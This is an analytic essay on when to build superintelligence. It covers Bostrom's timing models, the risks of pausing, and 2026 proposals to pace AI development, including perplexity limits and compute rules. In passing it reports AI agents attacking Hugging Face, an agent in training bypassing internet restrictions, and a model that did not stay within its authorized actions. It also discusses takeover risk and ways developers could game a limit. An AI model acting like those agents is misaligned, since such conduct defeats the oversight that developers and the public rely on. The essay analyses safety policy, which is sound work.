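In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause between having AGI and fully deploying it is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

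Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also choose when AGI arrives. If the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, then pause for 1.3 years before full deployment. Full deployment still comes four years sooner than if AGI had arrived on schedule.

At his rates, the chance of catastrophe at launch in this example would be about 10% with the faster plan and 8% with the slower one. The faster plan would avoid four years of ordinary deaths but expose everyone to two extra percentage points of risk.

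Bostrom's advice also relies on somebody being able to stop once AGI exists. He says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months. A lead that size might allow the short pause but not the 1.3-year one, unless rivals agreed to stop too. Extra investment helps developers reach AGI quickly, as he advises, but it may make pausing afterwards harder by financing several close competitors at once.

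The length of the pause should also depend on evidence. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and tests give imperfect information. The best plan is then a rule that allows an early launch if the system keeps passing and delays it if the system keeps failing. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause.

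The best length for a pause also depends on how many people are dying from other causes. If systems close to AGI spread biological weapons or provoked wars, more people would die during each year of waiting. Effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would make a longer pause better. If they cut death rates to the level Bostrom expects if superintelligence goes well, the best pause in the five-year scenario, starting from a 50% risk, would grow from 1.3 years to about six. One commenter reasonably complained that he shows how much such treatments would matter without estimating how likely they are, since all his results depend on how harmful waiting is.

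### How a pause can do harm

The models treat the launch date as something a single decision-maker can set. Bostrom warns that real attempts at a pause could go wrong, and lists fourteen ways this might happen. They include the following:

- A pause comes too early, seems pointless, and leaves people less willing to pause when it would help.
- Development moves to less careful companies, uncooperative states or secret programmes.
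- An exemption for national security moves the work from civilian to military projects.
- Governments build a strong apparatus to enforce the pause, and it makes society more authoritarian.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, so that people never get the benefits.

A pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The decision-makers may also tend to be neither very old nor very sick, which would give them personal reasons to wait. By the launch date, others like them will have replaced them and will have the same reasons to wait.

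The risks of a pause depend on who pauses. A leading company can pause only until a rival catches up, so it can't stop development for good. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings a greater risk of militarization. An international ban with effective inspections would leave fewer places for development to continue, so it is also the most likely to become permanent. If two countries are equally advanced in AI, Bostrom suggests that they agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

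He calls these dangers plausible but doesn't estimate their likelihood. One commenter thought that most of the list consisted of objections to weak versions of a pause, and that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but was unlikely to be too early in 2026. The list is more useful as a set of requirements for a well-designed pause than as a case against pausing.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused chips and known methods that builds up during a pause and allows AI to advance suddenly when the pause ends. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists a hardware overhang as something that could make AI more dangerous. After a pause with a large overhang, AI might advance as far in a few months as it otherwise would have in years, and people would have no chance to learn from the intermediate systems. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build dangerous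 models on ordinary consumer hardware, by which point no government could control them.

If the supply of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year during a three-year ban on larger training runs, it would be about 36 times as large at the end of the ban as at the start. That figure doesn't include any gains from better algorithms.

In the arrival-rate model, catching up after a pause could cancel most of its benefit. If superintelligence and readiness both had arrival rates of 5% a year, a three-year pause that had no other effect would lower the chance that superintelligence comes first from 50% to 43%. But suppose developers made up all the lost ground in the first year after the pause, raising the arrival rate of superintelligence to 20% for that year before it returned to 5%. The chance would then be 49%, almost the same as without a pause.

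This would happen only under certain conditions:

- The pause restricts training but lets companies keep accumulating chips and improving algorithms.
- Investors keep paying for chips that nobody may use for larger training runs.
- Developers can turn the stock into better systems quickly once the pause ends.
- The restrictions end all at once.

The second condition is uncertain. A ban would remove one of the main reasons to buy chips, but companies would still need many to serve customers with existing models. The third is doubtful too, because most research compute goes to experiments. If the pause also banned large experiments, developers would have untested methods when it ended and need time to find out which worked. A government could prevent the fourth by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps.

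An overhang is therefore a good argument against a pause that covers only the largest training runs and then suddenly ends, but a much weaker one against a pause that also limits chips and large experiments. Even with a complete overhang, a pause is still useful if society gets ready faster during it. In the example, the head start achieves little partly because readiness continues at its old rate of 5% a year.

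### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves those of future generations to later work. He also sets aside more exotic questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status, and says his results don't by themselves support any policy.

His earlier work mostly took the wider view. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays in technological development could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, for instance, a century's delay would take up only a ten-millionth of that time, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing all of it would justify the delay.

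The timing model can show how much difference this makes. Suppose that the only goal is humanity's survival, and that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year until superintelligence removes them. The cost of waiting is then that 0.1% a year, instead of the 2.5% of people who die. If the risk from AI starts at 50%, the best delays under the two goals are:

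| Yearly fall in AI risk | Goal: life expectancy of people alive now | Goal: humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

Delay still carries risks under the second goal. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* names synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as dangers that could grow while people wait. If other dangers had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the 38 years in the table would fall to 17.

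People could favor a longer wait without caring only about humanity's survival. One commenter asked what would happen if the living gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Suppose the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. By Bostrom's formula, launching superintelligence after 9.4 years gives the highest life expectancy, about 910 years, with a 19% risk. Waiting about 20 years would lower life expectancy to about 820 years and the risk to 6%, removing most of the remaining danger for a fairly small sacrifice.

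Faster growth might also protect future generations. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) accept that speeding up technology may raise the yearly risk of catastrophe for a while. But they argue it may lower the risk that a catastrophe ever happens, because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and gets richer sooner, which makes it willing to give up more for safety. If a level of technology carries a 0.1% risk a year, fifty years at that level carry a total risk of about 5%, and twenty-five years about half that.

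That reasoning works for dangers that build up over time, such as the yearly risk of nuclear war. The risk from launching a misaligned superintelligence is largely one-off, so getting there faster doesn't reduce it and may leave less time to make the launch safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also discuss accelerating all sectors equally, whereas AI investment is concentrated on capability. They make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk, and a race might meet both. Their argument supports general economic growth better than it supports the present surge of investment in AI.

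### Who gains, and who agreed to the risk

In Bostrom's calculations, everyone gets the longer life if the launch succeeds. Some commenters doubted this, and unequal access would lower the limit on acceptable risk. If only a tenth of people received the treatments and the rest still had 40 years, average remaining life after a success would be 176 years, and the limit would fall from 97% to about 77%. If one person in a hundred received them, the limit would be about 25%. Any risk of death would leave people who got no treatment worse off, even if the average rose.

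The reverse problem arises if a launch kills some people and spares others. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter pointed out that, under his simplest model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model leaves out distribution, that such a lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes, and that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. His reply answers the charge that he favours such killing, but it also shows that life expectancy alone can't determine whether a launch is right.

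Bostrom does discuss some inequality between people alive now. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch. But this assumes they would share in the benefits. Other commenters worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the superintelligence, and these don't appear in the models.

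In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects instead that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone goes ahead. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model maximizes. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question itself. He does not accept the paternalism of overriding them for their own good.

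Bostrom replied to a similar objection in the comments that a surgical patient makes the final decision, and that analysing the odds can inform the choice whoever makes it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But the surgery comparison is weakest where it concerns who bears the risk, because a patient risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's.

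Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". If critics attack the conclusions, he says, Bostrom can reply that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom answered commenters in much the same way. He would not defend the view as correct, but he thinks it may be part of a better one, and that philosophers normally work out what follows from a position before judging it. His abstract states the restriction, but it begins with the unqualified claim that superintelligence is like risky surgery. Readers who remember only that sentence will conclude more than the models support.

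### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts, such as how quickly safety work lowers the risk, whether having a finished AGI would speed up that work, how likely other catastrophes are, how fast chips would accumulate during a pause, and whether medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence. Researchers could learn more about these questions, but some answers may come too late, since nobody can observe how much a finished AGI helps safety work until one exists.

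Measurement can't settle whether people who may never be born have a claim on the living, how to weigh long lives for a few against early deaths for many, or whether a majority may impose a risk of extinction on everyone else. Surveys can record what people want but can't show that it is right. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic cited climate policy and nuclear waste rules as evidence that governments care about people not yet born. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these than on the present population, and often leave debts to the next generation. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

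Better evidence could also make the moral disagreement matter less. If safety work cut the risk from AI by 90% a year, someone who cared only about people alive now and someone who cared only about humanity's survival would choose launch dates less than 18 months apart. If it cut the risk by 1% a year, the first would launch immediately and the second would wait 170 years.

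## Measures to slow development or speed up readiness

During 2026, AI companies, their employees and outside researchers proposed several ways to delay superintelligence, and OpenAI and Anthropic each tried some of them.

### What each measure changes

In the arrival-rate model, a measure helps if it lowers the arrival rate of superintelligence or raises that of readiness. Some proposals only change the date when customers get access to an AI model, which does neither.

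| Measure | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Limits on compute for training and experiments | Slows the approach of superintelligence |
| Limits on AI systems doing AI research | Slows the approach of superintelligence |
| Delayed training runs | Slows the approach of superintelligence |
| Testing, audits and outside evaluators inside companies | Speeds up readiness |
| Better security and more alignment research | Speeds up readiness |
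| Holding back a finished model | Changes the release date |

By moving researchers from capability to alignment, a company slows its capability work and speeds up its alignment work at the same time.

Delaying a model's release does not by itself slow the growth of AI capabilities, because the company can use the model internally as soon as it is trained. If a model finishes training in March and the company holds it back until September, the model can still write code and run experiments for its successor from March onwards. The successor therefore arrives as early as it would have without the delay. In Carlsmith's terms, the capability frontier moved in March. The delay may even bring the successor forward if researchers get chips that would have served customers.

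Holding a model back gives testers time to find flaws before criminals can exploit them, and it keeps rivals from copying it. But the public and lawmakers see new capabilities later, so they have less time to prepare for the next ones.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. After an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stop letting them use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training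 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

A week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. This decision stopped a release, whereas the September pause also delayed training. OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

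OpenAI shelved one model but could build more capable ones. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that by late November the company had published a progress graph that included a model called GPT-6.2 and an even better internal one. OpenAI may have trained one or both before the pause.

Anthropic slowed development without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues it had found in its internal systems.

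Anthropic suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A newly trained model that advances the frontier is not allowed to work on future models for its first 14 days, except on safety.

Much AI development continued in the meantime. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), and its older models could still help with research. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A Washington Post report, cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, had already observed that companies calling for a slower pace kept releasing advanced models.

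Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but six weeks makes little difference in the arrival-rate model. If superintelligence and readiness each had an arrival rate of 5% a year, and every developer stopped for six weeks, the chance that superintelligence arrives first would fall from 50% to 49.7%. Most of the benefit would have to come from the work done in those weeks, such as setting up security for the new model's weights before they exist.

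The delay shows that a company can postpone a major training run within weeks of selling shares to the public. It is much harder to tell how much later the next model will arrive, because Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks finding better algorithms and the company could make up some of the time in later stages of training. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. A long extension while rivals pulled ahead would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic will give up speed for safety.

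### What the insiders asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that automated research might advance AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and the AI company Thinking Machines.

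The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, which they said the world lacked, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They differed about how to begin. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

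In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

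He also wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His case for slowing down thus relies on a point that optimists also make, that readiness grows with capability.

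His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democracies agree on, with government support, and coordination with authoritarian states as far as verification allows. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for American law:

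1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would carry out the mandatory testing that he had called for in June, and the government could now block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside each company.
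4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole.

The first three measures mainly speed up readiness, though a power to block training can also slow the development of AI capabilities. They cover a model's whole development, which earlier laws on released models mostly do not.

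The fourth principle addresses the feedback loop most directly, because it sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Anthropic's figure of 14 days would allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year, while 60 days would allow six and 90 days four. A generation already takes months, so the rule would cause little delay now and would bind only if the loop became fast enough to be dangerous. It would not limit what people and older models achieved during the wait, or how large an improvement each round made.

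*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with much of the legal programme but not with the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will lead other companies to compete on safety, and he admits this works better if Anthropic is ahead, although being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a safety standard that he considers far too low.

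### OpenAI's reply

Altman endorsed pacing in September but said it did not mean stopping. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models and that companies now had to make development itself safe. OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expected to raise capability significantly. He saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law.

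On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two industry standards. The first would set an agreed limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety improved and people became more capable. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. They argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond human understanding. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

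The two companies differ most over who should set the limits. Amodei wants them set by law, while OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement among developers, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Perplexity as a speed gauge

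OpenAI wants to set thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every possible token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower log-perplexity. If p were always 50%, it would be 0.69. Log-perplexity is the same kind of loss that scaling laws describe.

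Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures in its *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the mathematical results.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
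|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki thinks that AI might produce a surge of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring are unlikely to keep up. He therefore proposes a limit on perplexity and other measurements that no developer would cross until people can monitor AI in some specified new way, such as a successor to methods that read a model's written reasoning. Such a rule has the advantage of tying capability to readiness, because developers would have to wait longer if safety research took longer than expected.

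The number has serious weaknesses. Mint's *Explained* lists four that Pachocki acknowledged: developers use different test data, perplexity does not measure any task people care about, it does not reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

Comparing models is difficult even on the same text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.65, and only the second seems to have passed the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the developers would still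 have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

Omitting later training is a bigger problem. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, because nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's value would have allowed most of that progress. Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it.

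In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that companies could cheat on the limit. A model trained never to use the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but might still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms without using them, which would create an overhang. And existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

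They still think the limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable outsider judged whether companies kept to it, because later agreements could fill the gaps. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes it for a limit on capability in general. The limit also needs a number, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Nobody foresaw which capabilities would appear at which values, so any choice would involve a good deal of guesswork.

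### Rules for American companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers more detailed rules, which the US government could impose without waiting for other countries. Its proposals run from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. A temporary pause would require companies to use all their compute for serving customers, so that none was left for training.
2. Compute shares would require them to spend, for example, at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capability.
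3. An age limit would let a model help with AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
4. A risk ceiling would require each company to keep its estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level.

The government would start with the pause, or skip it if the danger seemed far enough off. It would then choose the second or third rule, and move to the fourth once it had competent assessors.

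Auditors inside the companies would enforce the shares by checking how each company used its chips. Serving customers can also help with training, so companies would have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by AI elsewhere. Protection for whistleblowers would help to catch cheating, and harsh penalties would help to deter it.

Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that slipped capability research into that share would be paying for work its competitors could use. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The project therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5% and raising it if the rule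 works.

Limiting capability work to a small, fixed share of compute would slow progress less than it might seem. Suppose a company now uses half its compute on capability and the rule cuts this to 5%, a tenth as much. At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, so the company would fall back by about ten and a half months and then grow as fast as before. Fewer experiments would also slow the search for better algorithms, so the true delay would be longer. The AI Futures Project itself regards the timing as a flaw, because most of the extra time would come while systems were still fairly weak. Its age limit would instead slow progress most when progress would otherwise be fastest, because it would allow little more than one round of self-improvement a year. It would also let the public use a model before that model began to help build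 its successor.

The risk ceiling would limit the danger directly, so a company could move quickly when that was safe. In the project's example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation might cut that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. This corresponds to a ceiling of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies.

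Three companies at that ceiling for 18 months would run a total risk of about 42%. But if the slower pace stretched the period to 30 months under the same ceiling, the total would be 60%. To prevent this increase, the law has to lower the monthly ceiling as the period gets longer or limit the total as well. The project admits that even 1% is enormous, and contrasts it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

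The risk ceiling also depends on judgement, which companies will try to influence and a hostile government could abuse. An official who wants to punish a company can more easily exaggerate its risk score than its use of chips. For the next few years, a rule that outsiders can check, such as a limit on chip use, may therefore work better even though it is cruder.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now, but all want moderate trials to start immediately so that auditors and officials can learn how to do it.

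### International agreement and a full moratorium

A country's own rules can delay AI development only for as long as its lead over other countries allows. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers an international agreement, the Plan A described in *AI 2040*. It estimates that American rules alone could gain about a year, while an agreement that included China might gain years or even decades.

Plan A uses broadly similar rules but needs stronger checks, because a state can tamper with equipment and hide data centres more easily than a company can. The parties could modify data centres so that their chips can run existing models but not train new ones. Network taps, which record the traffic between chips, could help inspectors tell the two uses apart, since large-scale training requires constant heavy traffic among thousands of chips. Governments would also have to search for "dark compute",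 chips outside the agreement. Plan A would make all AI research public, which would make cheating easier to spot and remove much of the reward for private discoveries.

A large overhang of chips would build up during a long agreement, so the project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which both sides' chips would be destroyed if the agreement collapsed. This would discourage either side from leaving, but each would have to trust that an accident or a false alarm would not trigger the destruction.

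A full moratorium would go further and forbid superintelligence until agreed conditions are met, as the Statement on Superintelligence demands. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very strict version that would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Inspectors would need a register of chips, access to data centres, and help from the few companies that make advanced chips. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips to make even a temporary pause credible.

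A moratorium also has to account for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after five years a training run of the permitted size would achieve as much as one 243 times larger would today. So the permitted size has to keep falling, or the ban has to cover research into better algorithms. Such research is much harder to police than data centres, because a few people can do some of it with little equipment.

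The arrival-rate model shows why supporters accept these difficulties. With both rates at 5% a year, a one-year halt lowers the chance that superintelligence comes first from 50% to only 48%. If an intense effort raised the arrival rate of readiness to 30% during that year, the chance would fall to 37%. A moratorium that cut the arrival rate of superintelligence to 0.5%, and held until society was ready, would lower the chance to 9%. Even if the moratorium also cut the arrival rate of readiness to 2%, because researchers had no new systems to study, the chance would be 20%. But the last two figures hold only if the moratorium lasts, and the worst outcome might be a moratorium that careful countries obeyed while others worked in secret.

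Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that his own plan also requires verification and an understanding with China, but a moratorium would require much more of both, and for longer.

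### How much of a lead the United States could spend

The most common objection to a domestic slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis estimates how much American companies could slow down before that happened. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

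The estimate combines several findings. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, and that this alone should give a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that Chinese companies make up about six and a half months of that through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The 13-month figure is at least consistent with other figures, since effective compute that grows 14-fold a year takes between 12 and 13 months to grow 16-fold.

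ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else, because distillation is only one advantage of being second. A company a few months behind can also buy training data after the price has dropped, copy methods that others have shown to work, or steal secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow and would slow down too, at least somewhat.

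The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's author thinks that American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese ones, and would add two months to the lead.
- Chinese developers do not find more efficient methods faster than American ones. The author thinks companies with more compute have the advantage here, because they can run more experiments.
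- Evidence on the value of distillation is scarce, and the author suspects that the total benefit of following is larger than six and a half months.
- Distillation continues to work. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Chinese companies can still learn from the code a model writes, even if its reasoning is hidden.

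On this analysis, limits on compute or AI-run research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release would shrink it even less, because if American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from them. However, these delays would not slow development inside the American companies.

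The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted completely. ChinaTalk builds partly on the project's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies. Both suggest that the United States could slow down temporarily without losing its lead, especially if it used the time to stop the theft of models. But even a year is shorter than the 17 months of safety work in Gan's scenario. If American rules lasted much longer than a year, the United States would need an agreement with China or would have to speed up again.

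The United States and China have barely begun to talk about AI. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called the talks an AI dialogue, and the next exchange was due by November. The reporting channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, which would improve readiness slightly, but it doesn't limit anyone's training runs. Amodei wants American controls on chip exports to continue while the two countries talk.

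### Motives, investors and the president

Some critics think Amodei is mainly protecting his company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) takes this view, noting that Anthropic has just sold shares to the public and is asking for regulation rather than a halt. It also claims that Anthropic and its circle have financial and personal ties to the organizations that would do the evaluating. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker that large companies would write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could switch AI off.

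A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be right, so it makes more sense to examine the rules than the motives. Two of Amodei's positions don't fit the accusation well. He wants a federal law to leave states free to regulate more strictly, and he says companies that obey it should still be liable for harm they cause carelessly. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both. The point about evaluators is stronger, because an auditor who depends on the industry for money or friends may hesitate to condemn it. A government could address this by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, much as it does with the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent. Le Pogam's worry about officials would then matter more, which is a reason to prefer simple rules that leave them little discretion.

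Investors are a newer source of pressure. Before its share sale, Anthropic warned them that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Its shares rose 5% on the day it announced the delay, but that is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a year without a new model. Anthropic must also pay roughly $70 billion for computing within a year, or about $8 billion every six weeks on average, whether or not the chips are training anything. A rule that reserves compute for customers would ease this pressure, because the chips would still earn money. A rule that applied to every company would ease it further, since no investor could gain by moving to a less careful rival.

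Weak verification undermines voluntary pauses in particular. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and its perplexity figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check. Evaluators inside the companies could fix much of this verification problem in the United States, and they could start before anyone agrees on a limit. They would not detect a project that its owners had kept secret.

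President Trump is the most immediate obstacle to a binding American rule. He said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026), and days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would need two-thirds of both chambers to pass a law over his veto. He has accepted some measures, including the talks with China and the voluntary accord he signed with American companies. Until he changes his mind or leaves office, most efforts to pace AI development will probably have to come from the states and the companies, and neither can negotiate a treaty with China.
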